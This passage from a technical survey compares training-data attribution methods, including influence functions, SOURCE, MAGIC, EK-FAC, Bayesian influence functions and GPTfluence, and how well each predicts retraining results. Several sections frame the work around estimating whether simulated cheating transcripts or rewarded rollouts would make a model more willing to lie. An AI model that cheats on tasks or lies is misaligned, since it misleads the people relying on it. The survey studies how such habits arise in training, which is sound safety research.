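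The study covers one model size and one insertion point, very early in training. A sample inserted near the end might have a clearer effect on the final model. The study also measures the probability of the passage itself, and the effect on a broader habit, such as a willingness to lie, might fade at a different rate.

### Influence that changes sign during training

The same sample can have opposite effects at different points in training. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) draw on singular learning theory to predict when this should happen. The theory describes how a network can learn in stages, with fairly abrupt transitions from one kind of solution to another.

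One way to estimate influence at a checkpoint is to sample many slightly altered versions of the model and record each version's loss on two examples. If the two losses tend to rise and fall together, their covariance is positive, and giving one example more weight in training should lower the loss on the other. If the covariance is negative, the extra weight should raise it.

During a transition, the sampled versions may include some that use the old solution and some that use the new one. If p is the share using the old one, then

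covariance = average covariance within each solution + p × (1 − p) × D₁ × D₂

where D₁ and D₂ are the differences in average loss between the two solutions on the two examples. Suppose the average covariance within each solution is 0.1, and the new solution lowers the loss by 2 on one example but raises it by 1 on the other. When p is 0.99, the total is about 0.08. When p is 0.5, it is −0.4. The examples help each other before the transition and interfere with each other in the middle of it. The second term is largest when p is 0.5, which is why the theory predicts peaks in influence at transitions as well as changes of sign.

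The team tested this on a small network that learns the features of plants and animals. The network first learns to tell animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and then dogs from cats. Early on, training on a dog example helps it learn about sparrows, since both are animals. Later, when the network has to separate mammals from birds, the dog example makes its predictions about sparrows worse. Retraining without the dog example gave the same pattern. In another test, they removed examples only for short periods, and removal did the most damage when the examples' estimated influence was at its peak.

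The sign of an influence also changed during Pythia's training. Training on an opening or closing bracket, or a similar mark, at first helped the model learn the others, but soon hindered this as the model learned to distinguish them. Tokens in patterns that had occurred earlier in the same text also influenced one another. This influence began to rise around step 128, peaked around step 30,000 and then declined, in line with earlier findings on when these models learn to continue such patterns. In a small language model trained from scratch, giving these patterns extra weight just as the ability to continue them began to form sped up its development much more than doing so earlier.

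The Pythia results are averages over whole classes of tokens and were estimated without retraining. They also rely on a theory of idealised Bayesian learning, and Lee, Smith and colleagues acknowledge that its link to ordinary training is still incomplete. Still, the retraining results in the small network are a strong reason not to treat an insertion estimate from one checkpoint as a fixed property of the sample. A total over a whole run can also mislead, because a sample that helped at one stage and hurt at another could score near zero.

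### Approximating the rest of the run

Calculating a sample's effect on the final model requires multiplying the change in the parameters by (I − ηH) once for every remaining step. Doing this exactly means storing the parameters from every step, which takes far too much space for a large model. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method called SOURCE that needs only a handful of checkpoints (six in the paper).

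SOURCE divides the run into segments and treats the learning rate, the average gradient and the average Hessian as constant within each one. Along a direction with curvature σ, the fraction of a change that survives a segment of K steps is then approximately

exp(−η × K × σ)

For a shrinkage of 0.01 per step over 1,000 steps, the approximation gives 0.000045, close to the exact value of 0.000043. The researcher multiplies a change made in an early segment by the surviving fraction for each later segment. The method therefore suits models that go through several kinds of training. For example, it can estimate how much of an effect from pre-training remains after fine-tuning.

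An example may appear at any step in a segment, so SOURCE averages over its possible positions. Apart from the example's gradient and the size of the dataset, its contribution along each direction is

(1 − exp(−η × K × σ)) / σ

An influence function uses 1/σ instead, because it assumes that the model settles at a new optimum. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a segment of 100 steps, both SOURCE and the influence function give about 1 when the curvature σ is 1. When σ is 0.001, SOURCE gives about 10 and the influence function gives 1,000, because 100 steps would take the model only 1% of the way to the new optimum in such a flat direction. The influence function can therefore greatly overstate an example's effect on a model that has not finished training.

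Bae and colleagues tested SOURCE on regression, image classification, text classification and language modelling. It predicted the results of retraining without groups of examples better than earlier methods did, and its advantage was clearest for models that had not converged or had been trained in several stages.

Those tests removed real examples, but the formula can also score an example that was absent from the run, because it uses only the example's gradient at the checkpoints, not its position in the data. Reversing the sign of the estimated effect of removing an example gives the estimated effect of adding it. For a simulated sample inserted at a particular checkpoint, the researcher could apply the surviving fractions directly to the difference between the two updated copies. Bae and colleagues did not test either use. Averaging the Hessian over a long segment would also miss the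 kind of growth that Speck and Shepard observed.

### Differentiating through the whole run

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids these approximations by computing the derivative of the final behaviour measure m with respect to each training example's weight. The calculation starts with the gradient of m at the end of training and works backwards through every update, including the changes to Adam's running averages. At each step it gives the derivative for every example in that batch, so one backward pass through the run scores the entire training set for one behaviour measure.

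The calculation needs the model's state at each step in reverse order. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) had already found a way to avoid storing every state in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*. They save a few states and rerun stretches of training to recover the rest, which works if the training code is deterministic. In practice, MAGIC takes about three to five times as much computation as the training run.

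Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of examples, retrained with the same seed and data order, and compared the actual losses with MAGIC's predictions. When they removed 1% of the data, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96 for a small image classifier and 0.97 for fine-tuning Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter language model. Earlier methods reached about 0.25 for the image classifier and did no better than chance for Gemma. MAGIC's accuracy fell as they removed more data, because it predicts from a derivative, which gives exact predictions only for very small changes.

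The method also requires the final model to respond smoothly to changes in the data. Engstrom and colleagues found that models trained in the ordinary way often do not, and that the derivatives can be infinite. Larger batches, wider networks and small changes to the architecture helped, but slightly reduced accuracy. Another solution is to train normally for a few hundred steps and start the calculation from there. This suits an insertion at a later checkpoint, because the calculation doesn't need to include the steps before it.

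In MAGIC's notation, an example absent from training has a weight of zero, so the method could in principle score an absent example. However, Ilyas and Engstrom computed the derivatives with every example present and tested only removals. Engstrom and colleagues came closer to scoring absent examples when they used derivatives to select training data. At one chosen step, they added every candidate in a large pool to the batch with a weight of zero, including candidates outside the current training set. The zero weights left the run unchanged, but the derivative for each candidate estimated how slightly increasing its weight at that step would change the loss at the end of training.

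This is the closest published method to an insertion estimate that tracks a sample's effect to the end of the run. The candidates came from existing datasets, but a researcher could add simulated samples to the pool in the same way. To estimate the effect of a whole sample, the researcher would multiply the derivative by the weight the sample would have had in the batch.

The evidence that these scores are accurate is indirect. Engstrom and colleagues repeatedly added or removed copies of randomly chosen candidates according to the sign of each derivative. For Gemma-2B, the resulting selection raised accuracy from 35.2% with all the data to 36.7% on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, and from 41.2% to 42.5% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The signs must have been right often enough to improve the dataset, but this does not establish how accurate any one score was.

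The backward calculation is especially useful when a developer has many transcripts to test at the same checkpoint. One backward pass to that checkpoint computes how the final m responds to every parameter and running average, and each transcript then needs little more than its own gradient. Testing 200 transcripts by continuing training would take 200 partial runs. But each continued run produces an actual model on which the developer can measure any number of behaviours, while the backward calculation needs a new pass for each behaviour measure.

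*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* reduces the computation needed to score many behaviour measures. A backward pass started from any weighted combination of measures returns the same combination of their scores. The paper's two algorithms, MAGE and SPELL, choose a few combinations and use them, with one extra forward calculation for each, to estimate the scores for every measure separately. MAGE is designed to reproduce the scores as closely as possible, and SPELL to predict the results of retraining. Each outperformed existing alternatives at its own task, on a small image classifier and on a language model with 92 million parameters.

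If m is an average over 50 test answers, a single ordinary pass is enough, because the average is already one combination of them. The new algorithms help when the researcher wants a separate score for each answer. They are defined for examples in the training set, but adding candidates with a weight of zero would extend them to examples outside it, as it does for MAGIC.

### How far ahead the calculation works

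Exact differentiation can fail over a long pre-training run. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) applied MAGIC to language models with 86 million and 152 million parameters, trained from scratch on equal amounts of web text and arithmetic. The training data included problems that require multiplying and then adding, and the behaviour measure was the loss on problems that require adding and then multiplying.

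In the smaller model, the derivative grew by 0.4% to 0.5% with each step the calculation went back, or roughly 90-fold every 1,000 steps. Over the full run of 30,518 steps, it exceeded the largest number the format could store, and 45% of the scores were unusable. Limiting the derivative's size at each step prevented the overflow, but the resulting scores had rank correlations of only 0.17 and 0.22 with the results of retraining, no better than chance for a test of that size.

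Predictions were much more accurate over short stretches of training. The researchers trained the larger model for 100 steps from each of four checkpoints and predicted the effect of removing 1% of the new text. The median rank correlation was 0.99 for three of the checkpoints and 0.86 for the one where the model had just begun to solve the test problems. In the smaller model, with 256 sequences per batch, the correlation was between 0.57 and 0.94 over 100 steps, 0.28 over 200 and −0.08 over 400.

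Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues also found that a simple dot product predicted poorly even over 100 steps. They scored each piece of text by the dot product of its gradient and the test gradient at the starting checkpoint, and the scores' correlations with the retraining results ranged from −0.08 to 0.21. The test was harder than it would be for an insertion estimate, because the model trained on most of the text well after that checkpoint and the dot product ignored Adam's scaling. The result is still a reason not to treat a one-step estimate as a forecast, even of the near future.

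For a handful of samples, a developer can avoid the calculation by training both copies, and a third with a control text, for another 100 steps on the real batches that followed. Each copy takes 101 updates, far fewer than a full run, and the comparison includes any growth or change of sign in the effect over those steps.

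## Other estimators that accept unseen examples

Several methods designed for real training data, including TracIn, need only an example's gradient or loss, so they can also score a text that the model never trained on. Apart from TracIn, these methods differ from an insertion estimate mainly in what they assume about the rest of training. For instance, an influence function treats the new example as a permanent addition to the training set and estimates the parameters to which the model would converge.

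### The influence function

Influence functions come from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought them to modern machine learning. Let J be the average loss on N training examples, and suppose that training has reached the minimum of J, where its gradient is zero. Now add an example z with a small weight ε, so that training minimises J + ε × (loss on z). The minimum shifts slightly, and at the new minimum the two gradients cancel:

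∇J + ε × g_z = 0

Call the shift in the parameters d. Because ∇J was zero before the shift, it is now approximately H × d, where H is the Hessian of J. Hence H × d = −ε × g_z, or

d = −ε × H⁻¹ × g_z

The inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, turns a change in the gradient back into the change in parameters that would produce it. The change in the behaviour measure follows as before:

change in m ≈ −ε × ∇m · (H⁻¹ × g_z)

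Adding one full example to N others corresponds to ε = 1/N. Unlike an insertion estimate, the formula has no term for the real examples, because their average gradient is zero at the minimum. The derivation does not require z to come from the training data. Guu and colleagues show that the formula also describes a single hypothetical step on z with Newton's method, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse Hessian.

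Multiplying by the inverse Hessian can reverse the ranking of two samples. Suppose a model has two parameters that don't interact in the loss, with a curvature of 1 along the first and 0.01 along the second. H⁻¹ then multiplies the first entry of a gradient by 1 and the second by 100. Let ∇m be (1, 1), and let samples A and B have gradients (−0.5, 0) and (0, −0.05). The table shows the change in m per unit of weight when the sample stays in the training data at every step and the learning rate is 0.1.

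| Steps | Sample A | Sample B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 3.16 |
| New minimum | 0.50 | 5.00 |

After one step, A has ten times the effect of B, but the ratio is reversed at the new minimum. B overtakes A after about 105 steps because later batches barely undo changes along flat directions.

The better ranking for a developer to use depends on how often the sample would appear. The one-step ranking is more accurate, at least at first, for a cheating transcript that would appear only once. The influence function's ranking becomes more relevant if the reward function would keep rewarding similar transcripts for the rest of the run.

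### What the formula estimates in an unfinished network

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum, that training has reached it, and that the added weight is small. Neural networks break the first two assumptions because they have many minima and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them. The Hessian also often has directions with zero or negative curvature. *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out that the formula is then undefined. Koh and Liang reported that approximations could still be informative when the assumptions fail, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, says that the original form performs poorly in practice.

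Researchers usually replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, a related matrix that has no negative curvatures for the usual losses, and add a constant λ, called damping, to every curvature so that none is zero. Damping also reduces the magnification of flat directions. With λ at 0.1, samples A and B from the table both score 0.45, and any larger value ranks A above B again. The ranking can therefore depend on the λ that the researcher chose to make the calculation work.

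Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, compared these repaired estimates with leave-one-out retraining. The two agreed well for logistic regression and poorly for neural networks. They traced the disagreement to five sources, of which three accounted for most of it:

- Retraining starts from random parameters, while the influence function starts from the trained ones.
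- Damping holds the model near those trained parameters.
- If the model had not finished training, retraining also changes it by training it for longer, which has nothing to do with the example.

Bae, Ng and colleagues treat these three as differences in the question being answered rather than errors. The other two, the linear approximation and the inexact solution for H⁻¹, were at least ten times smaller in most of the networks they tested.

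The question that the repaired formula does answer has a forbidding name, the proximal Bregman response. Start from the model as it is and add the new example. Then find the parameters that minimise

(change in predictions on the training data) + (λ/2) × (distance moved)² + ε × (loss on z)

For a language model, the first term measures how far the new next-token probabilities have moved from the old ones, averaged over the training data, whether or not the old predictions were right. The first two terms are zero at the current parameters, so without z the parameters would not change, even if the model was only half trained. With z, they change until the increase in the first two terms would outweigh any further reduction in the loss on z.

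A reader of the blog post *Influence functions* asked why anyone interpreting a model should care about this objective when their real interest is in retraining. The post's author replied that the objective may still show what kind of information the model extracts from similar text, but conceded that it would miss data that had set off an abrupt change earlier in training. The objection is weaker for a hypothetical example, because the researcher often wants to know how the current model would respond. However, the calculation holds the model's other predictions in place, while real training would keep changing them. Grosse and colleagues expect influence functions to miss the formation of complex circuits and large reorganisations of what a model has learned.

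### EK-FAC and large language models

The Hessian of a model with 52 billion parameters would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, far too many to store. Older methods avoid storing it by solving for H⁻¹ × ∇m iteratively, in possibly thousands of steps that each take about as much computation as a gradient. According to Grosse and colleagues, nobody had applied influence functions to a model with more than 300 million parameters before their work in 2023. They applied them to a model with 52 billion by using an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature).

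EK-FAC ignores interactions between the network's layers. Within a layer, a weight's gradient for one token is the product of an input to the layer and the gradient at one of its outputs. If the inputs and output gradients are independent, two small tables are enough to describe the layer's curvature. One records how the inputs vary together, and the other records how the output gradients vary together. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, the full table of curvatures would have 16 trillion entries, while the two small tables have 17 million in total.

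The independence assumption is false in general, so EK-FAC corrects for it. EK-FAC takes the directions of high and low curvature from the small tables, then measures the average squared gradient along each direction instead of inferring it. To apply the inverse, it divides a gradient's component in each direction by that average plus λ.

In Grosse and colleagues' tests, EK-FAC was about as accurate as an older iterative method and much faster. The tests measured accuracy against the proximal Bregman response, so they don't establish how well either method predicts the result of retraining. They also covered only the parameters in the layers that process each token separately, leaving out the attention layers, which carry information between tokens. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) measured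 the effect of this omission in a language model with about 1.6 million analysed parameters, a quarter of them in attention layers. Leaving out the attention parameters lowered the accuracy score from 0.61 to 0.52.

EK-FAC suits a developer with many simulated samples. Once the tables exist, the developer computes H⁻¹ × ∇m once for each behaviour measure. Each additional transcript then requires one gradient and one dot product.

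### Bayesian influence functions

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the Hessian altogether. They use the kind of covariance with which Lee, Smith and colleagues followed influence through training, computed over many slightly altered models near the checkpoint. If one example gets more weight, the average of m over these nearby models changes at a rate of exactly

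−(covariance of the loss on z with m)

If nearby models with a low loss on a cheating transcript also tend to give a high probability to a lie, the covariance is negative, and adding the transcript should make the lie more likely.

To generate the nearby models, Kreer and colleagues run noisy training from the checkpoint. Each step follows the gradient of a real batch, pulls the parameters back towards the checkpoint and adds random noise. They record the losses on all the texts of interest as they go. The method never needs the gradient of z, and z can have a weight of zero in the training data, so simulated samples need no special treatment. To a first approximation, the result equals the damped influence function, with the strength of the pull towards the checkpoint acting as λ.

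On CIFAR-10, the method matched EK-FAC at predicting how models would behave when retrained on random subsets of the images. It did worse on language. When Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned a Pythia model with 14 million parameters, the method's correlation with the retraining results was 0.110, against 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for a plain dot product of gradients. The standard deviations were all above 0.1, so the order of the three is uncertain, but 0.110 was already the method's best result from a wide search over settings. Kreer and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of sampling the nearby models properly and expect to close it.

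The choice of settings can also affect the sign of the estimated influence. For a photograph of a lemon, the Bayesian method and EK-FAC sometimes gave pictures of oranges opposite signs. Kreer and colleagues suggest that both could be right, because a picture of an orange may help the model recognise fruit but may also make it harder to tell oranges from lemons. Sampling models over a wider or narrower region may bring out one effect or the other.

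The method has no fitting stage, which helps when there are few texts to score. On a model with 2.8 billion parameters, it scored 400 training sequences against 18 test answers about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC. But it needs a lot of computation for an insertion estimate. With the 2,000 nearby models used in that comparison, scoring 200 transcripts against 50 answers would take 500,000 forward passes, in addition to the noisy training. The dot product took 1,250 forward and 1,250 backward passes for the same job. A transcript that the developer thinks of later would need a new run, unless all 2,000 models had been saved.

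### Simulating a training run

The simulator in Guu and colleagues' *Simfluence* uses no gradients at all. It learns from records of past training runs and predicts a test example's loss after each step of a new one:

new loss = a × (old loss) + b

Every training example has its own two numbers, and a and b are the sums of those numbers over the batch. Suppose two examples each halve the loss when the model trains on either one alone. Starting from a loss of 100, the first lowers it to 50 and the second to 25, in either order. The simulator can therefore represent the weaker effect of a near-duplicate, which adding up fixed scores would miss.

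To fit these numbers for a task, Guu and colleagues used 20 fine-tuning runs on different selections from the same pool of examples. They then predicted the final losses of ten new runs on further selections. When they trained only a small number of parameters, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was about 0.89 on each of two tasks. When they fine-tuned every parameter of another model, the correlations were between 0.38 and 0.57.

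All of these runs used examples that the simulator had already been fitted to. The fitting procedure would leave both of a new example's numbers at zero. Suppose that each familiar example contributes about 0.25 to *a* in a batch of four, so that the loss normally changes little. If a new example replaces one of the four, *a* drops to 0.75, and the simulator predicts that the loss will fall by a quarter, whatever the new text contains. Guu and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator can't handle unseen examples, and propose computing the numbers from an example's text instead.

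*On Training Data Influence of GPT Models* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents such a simulator, GPTfluence. A separate, fixed language model turns each training and test example into a list of numbers representing its content. The simulator learns to compute a training example's contributions to a and b from its list and the test example's list. It can take any text as input, including text that no training run has used.

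They tested it on fine-tuning runs of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model. The tasks were RTE, which is judging whether one sentence follows from another, and WebNLG, which is turning structured data into prose. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual final losses.

| New to the simulator | RTE | WebNLG |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 0.913 | 0.892 |
| Test examples | −0.024 | 0.123 |
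| Both | −0.048 | 0.190 |

The high correlation in the first row may not reflect success with hypothetical examples, because it compares the test examples with one another. A simulator could score well by learning only which test examples end with high losses, without using any information about the new training examples. The near-zero correlations for new test examples fit this explanation. The mean squared error in the loss was also higher with unseen training examples, at about ten times its usual value on RTE and more than a hundred times on WebNLG.

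GPTfluence did worse still when the training examples were of kinds it had not been fitted on. In runs that mixed several tasks, the correlations were −0.08 for RTE and 0.36 for WebNLG. A cheating transcript unlike anything in past runs would be this kind of example. The simulator produces an estimate in about 0.2 seconds, but Chai and colleagues carried out more than 350 training runs to build and test it. To predict lying, a developer would need past runs in which someone had measured lying at every step.

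### Running the calculation in reverse

A researcher can estimate how training on a sample would change the loss on an answer by training on the answer and measuring the change in the sample's loss. This works because the dot product of two gradients is the same in either order. In the earlier two-parameter example, the sample's gradient is (−1, 1) and ∇m is (0.3, 0.4), where m is the log-probability of a lie. With a learning rate of 0.1, a step on the sample moves the parameters by (0.1, −0.1) and lowers m by 0.01, so the loss on the lie rises by 0.01. A step on the lie moves the parameters by (0.03, 0.04), and the loss on the sample also rises by 0.01.

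This symmetry is exact only for small steps. It still holds when the gradient is multiplied by an inverse Hessian, and also when Adam divides it by √v, if v stays fixed. It can fail if v changes with the new gradient or if the steps are long enough for curvature to matter. The mirrored influence hypothesis is that the symmetry holds well enough in practice.

In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) trace a model's output back to its training data by making two copies of the model and taking ten steps with each, one making the output more likely and the other making it less likely. They scale the steps to limit changes to the parameters that matter most to the rest of the training data. Then they compute the loss on every training example under both copies and rank the examples by the size of the difference.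 Comparing the two copies with each other is mathematically better than comparing one with the original model, because the squared terms in the change largely cancel.

They tested the method on two GPT-2-type models, one trained on Wikipedia abstracts and the other on books. For a generated sentence about ancient Rome that contained the phrase "centered on the city of Rome", the top-ranked passage contained the same phrase. For four texts generated by the model trained on books, they removed the highest-ranked passages and retrained. The loss on the generated texts rose more than it did after removing passages chosen by three other methods. This is direct evidence, though from very few texts.

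Berdoz and colleagues note that the method needs two full passes over the training data, which is impractical for a corpus of hundreds of billions of tokens. Simulated samples avoid this problem because the developer has to score only those samples. After the developer trains one copy of the model towards the lie and one away from it, scoring 200 transcripts with both copies takes 400 forward passes and no further gradients.

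However, the developer would have to keep the sign of the difference in loss. Berdoz and colleagues take the absolute value, which discards the direction of the effect. If the loss on a transcript is lower in the copy that trained towards the lie, then training on the transcript should make the lie more likely. For a reinforcement-learning rollout, the developer would also multiply the score by the rollout's advantage. The score would still omit the rollout's effect on the advantages of the rest of its group. Nobody appears to have tested this use of the method.

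The table compares these methods for scoring a simulated sample. It includes SOURCE and MAGIC, which estimate a sample's effect on the model at the end of a training run.

| Method | Question answered | Inputs needed | Cost | Later training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion estimate | How does m change if this batch includes the sample? | Checkpoint, optimizer state, real batch | Two updates and two measurements of m | Stops after the update |
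| TracIn's dot product | How would a small plain step on the sample change m? | Checkpoint, gradients of the sample and m | One gradient per sample | Ignored |
| Influence function with EK-FAC | How would the model adjust to the sample while disturbing its other predictions little? | Checkpoint, training data for the curvature, gradients | High to set up, then one gradient per sample | Replaced by settling near the current model |
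| Bayesian influence function | How would the average m of nearby models change with the sample's weight? | Checkpoint, training data, losses | Hundreds or thousands of forward passes per sample | Replaced by an average over nearby models |
| GPTfluence | What losses would a run that includes the sample produce? | Records of many past runs, the sample's text | Many training runs, then under a second per prediction | Predicted step by step |
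| Reverse calculation | How does training on the answer change the loss on the sample? | Checkpoint, a fixed answer | About 20 updates, then two forward passes per sample | Ignored |
| SOURCE | How much of the sample's effect remains at the end? | Several checkpoints, curvature for each segment | High to set up, then a few gradients per sample | Approximated in segments |
| MAGIC, with the sample at zero weight | How does the final m respond to a little of the sample? | The whole run, in repeatable form | Three to five times the run's computation | Followed exactly, with the later data fixed |

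## Testing the estimates against retraining

The most convincing way to check any of these estimators is to train a model on the changed data and measure the result. Researchers can do this in three ways, each suited to a different question.

| Test | What the researcher trains | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-out retraining | Complete runs with and without an example from the data | Did the finished model depend on this example? |
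| Add-in retraining | Complete runs with and without a hypothetical example | How would the finished model have differed if its data had included this example? |
| Branch retraining | Two continuations of one checkpoint, with and without the change | How does this particular model respond to the change as training continues? |

Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) note in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* that researchers accept retraining from scratch as the gold standard for measuring an example's contribution, and that leave-one-out is its simplest form. But leave-out retraining can't directly test whether a cheating transcript would have made a model lie more, because the transcript was never in the data. At best, a researcher can show that an estimator predicts the effects of removing real examples and then assume that it works as well for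 adding unseen ones, an assumption that is weakest when the training data is repetitive.

### Redundant examples

Suppose a model knows nothing about a fact and gives the right answer a probability of 0, and each document that states the fact closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 1. After n documents, the probability is 1 − 0.9^n.

| Documents already in the data | Effect of removing one | Effect of adding one |
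|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to remove | +0.1 |
| 1 | −0.1 | +0.09 |
| 10 | −0.039 | +0.035 |
| 100 | −0.000003 | +0.000003 |

Adding and removing have effects of similar size within a row, but the effects differ greatly between rows. Removing one document from a corpus with 100 such documents and retraining would have almost no effect, while adding the first one to a corpus without the fact would have an effect about 34,000 times as large. The 100 leave-one-out effects add up to only 0.0003, although removing all 100 documents together would lower the probability from almost 1 to zero.

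The error can also go the other way. If one document names a company's director and another gives the director's birthplace, a model may need both to say where the company's director was born. Removing either document would then stop the model from answering, but adding only one to a corpus that lacks both would not help it answer.

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, measured the effect of near-duplicates by fine-tuning 1,000 copies of GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. Their data contained 1,500 question-and-answer records, of which 1,000 were unique. The other 500 came from 100 questions, each appearing once with its true answer and four times with one token of the answer replaced at random. Each model trained on a random half of the records, so the researchers could compare a record's loss between models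 that had trained on it and models that hadn't.

Including a unique record lowered the loss on that record by 1.41 on average, compared with 0.50 for a record with near-duplicates. Yet the models reproduced the answers to the duplicated questions much better. Those answers scored 0.36 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with the true text that runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.07 for the unique questions. The effect of including a single record can therefore understate how well the models remember it when the data contains near-duplicates.

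The 0.50 figure also averages over models trained with different numbers of a record's near-duplicates. About one model in 16 was trained with none of the four, and about one in 16 with all four. Adding the first version of a record therefore probably had an effect well above 0.50, while removing one of five versions probably had an effect well below it.

Near-duplicates have the same effect in ordinary datasets. One CIFAR-10 picture had an influence of 0.6680 on the model's performance on that picture, and a near-duplicate in the dataset had an influence of 0.6681.

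In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, Dai and Gifford (2026) found that single training examples also lose their effect in large sets of images without deliberate duplicates. They studied diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. They kept the prompt and the noise the same and measured how much a generated image changed when they left out a single training image, all the images of one person or all the work of one artist. The largest change from any single omission tended to shrink as the training set grew from 256 to 162,770 images, which they call attribution decay. In one test with images made only of black and white pixels, 14 of 3,731 generated images didn't change at all, no matter which training image the researchers left out.

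Retraining a model for every omission would have been impractical, so the study used ablation, a technique introduced by Dai and Gifford (2024) in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*. Ablation averages the outputs of several small models trained on overlapping parts of the data. Each image is assigned to a different combination of these models, and deleting an image means dropping every model that trained on it. Because all the combinations are the same size and no two are identical, every other image still has at least one model that trained on it. If each image is assigned to 10 of 20 models, there are 184,756 possible combinations, enough for the largest dataset in the study.

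MIT's *When AI art has no author* quotes Gifford as saying that all previous methods were approximate. Ablation removes every trace of the deleted image, but it also discards the dropped models' training on other images, so the deleted image alone doesn't account for the change in the output. To check that this hadn't caused the decay, Dai and Gifford retrained 1,282 ordinary diffusion models from scratch on 256 or 1,024 pictures of handwritten digits, and the changes were again smaller with more data. The decay also persisted when they divided the data into 96 groups and removed one group at a time, so it didn't occur merely because one image is a smaller share of a larger dataset.

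Dai and Gifford conjecture that the features a model relies on are spread redundantly through its training data. If they are right, the finding is weak evidence about a hypothetical example unlike any in the data, because no other example would supply the same features. A developer should therefore search the training data for close relatives of a simulated sample before deciding how far results from real examples apply to it. Attribution decay is also an average tendency, so individual examples can depart from it. Image generators trained on around a billion images still produce near-copies of single training images, about once in a million outputs.

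### Noise between training runs

Complete runs also differ for reasons unrelated to the simulated sample. Suppose the behaviour measure m has a standard deviation of 0.02 across runs that differ only in their random seeds, and the true effect of the sample is 0.001. A researcher trains n independent runs with the sample and n without it, then compares the averages. The standard error of the difference is 0.02 × √(2/n).

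To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% significance level, the researcher needs the effect to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the power). Hence

n = 2 × (2.8 × 0.02 / 0.001)² ≈ 6,300

Testing a single sample would take about 12,600 training runs. An effect ten times as large would need a hundredth as many.

Pairing the runs can greatly reduce the number needed. The two runs in each pair share the same initial parameters, data order and other random choices, so much of the variation cancels when the researcher subtracts one result from the other. If r is the correlation between the paired results, the researcher needs about 6,300 × (1 − r) pairs, which is 630 for a correlation of 0.9 and 63 for 0.99.

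Small differences grew in Speck and Shepard's runs. Such differences have less time to grow in short branches, so the correlation is usually higher there than in complete runs.

If runs are exactly repeatable, the difference between a single pair of runs is the true effect of the sample for that seed and data order, with no measurement noise. The effect may be different for another seed, and repeating the same pair would never reveal this. Even with a correlation of 0.99, the differences between paired runs have a standard deviation of 0.0028, nearly three times the average effect. If the differences follow a normal distribution, about 36% of pairs will show an effect with the opposite sign to the average effect.

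### The linear datamodeling score

Leaving out many examples at once produces larger effects, which are easier to separate from noise. The linear datamodeling score (LDS), a common test of attribution methods, uses this approach. Researchers draw random subsets of the training data, train a model on each and measure m. They predict each result by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in that subset. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and measured values, usually averaged over many test questions.

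For example, suppose a method gives four training examples scores of 4, 2, 1 and −3 for their effect on m. Four models each train on a different pair:

| Scores of the two examples | Predicted total | Measured m |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 2 | 6 | 0.30 |
| 4 and 1 | 5 | 0.34 |
| 2 and 1 | 3 | 0.21 |
| 4 and −3 | 1 | 0.18 |

The predicted order is right except that the top two should be swapped, which gives an LDS of 0.8.

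Scores on language models are far lower. Dagli and colleagues tested their method, STRIDE, on models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters, using 256 training subsets and 500 test texts. STRIDE had the highest LDS at every model size, between 0.158 and 0.179. LoGRA, which works with compressed gradients, scored between 0.113 and 0.127. GTE, which compares the meaning of texts and uses no information about the trained model, did slightly better than LoGRA on the largest model. On four fine-tuning datasets, STRIDE scored between 0.16 and 0.40, but the highest score comes from a test with only five subsets.

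STRIDE learns small adjustments to the model's internal activations instead of using the full model's gradients. Each adjustment approximates the effect of training on one subset of the data. To explain an output, STRIDE applies each adjustment, records how the model's loss on that output changes, and looks for a small set of training examples whose presence in the subsets explains those changes. A simulated sample isn't in any of the subsets, so STRIDE would have to add it to some of them and relearn their adjustments.

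Dagli and colleagues also ran a version of the tail-patch test. They trained the models on the 10, 20 or 50 examples that STRIDE ranked highest for a test text, and compared the change in the text's log-probability with the change after training on random examples. Ten of the 12 results were negative, which in the paper's convention means that the top-ranked examples mattered more, but all except one were within 0.0065 of zero. The examples found by the method with the best LDS on these models had almost no more effect than random ones when the models trained on them again. One possible reason is that the models had already learned from those examples.

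The LDS also assumes that effects add up, which is false when examples are redundant. In the earlier example with 100 documents, a random half of the corpus would still contain about 50 of them, and the model would give the right answer with a probability of about 0.995. A method could score each of those documents at nearly zero and still have a good LDS, but its scores would badly underestimate the effect of adding one such document to a corpus that lacks the fact.

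A researcher could adapt the test to hypothetical examples by training each run on all the real data plus a random subset of a pool of simulated samples. The rank correlation would measure how well an estimator predicts the effects of adding samples, at least in groups.

### Removing the examples that a method ranks highest

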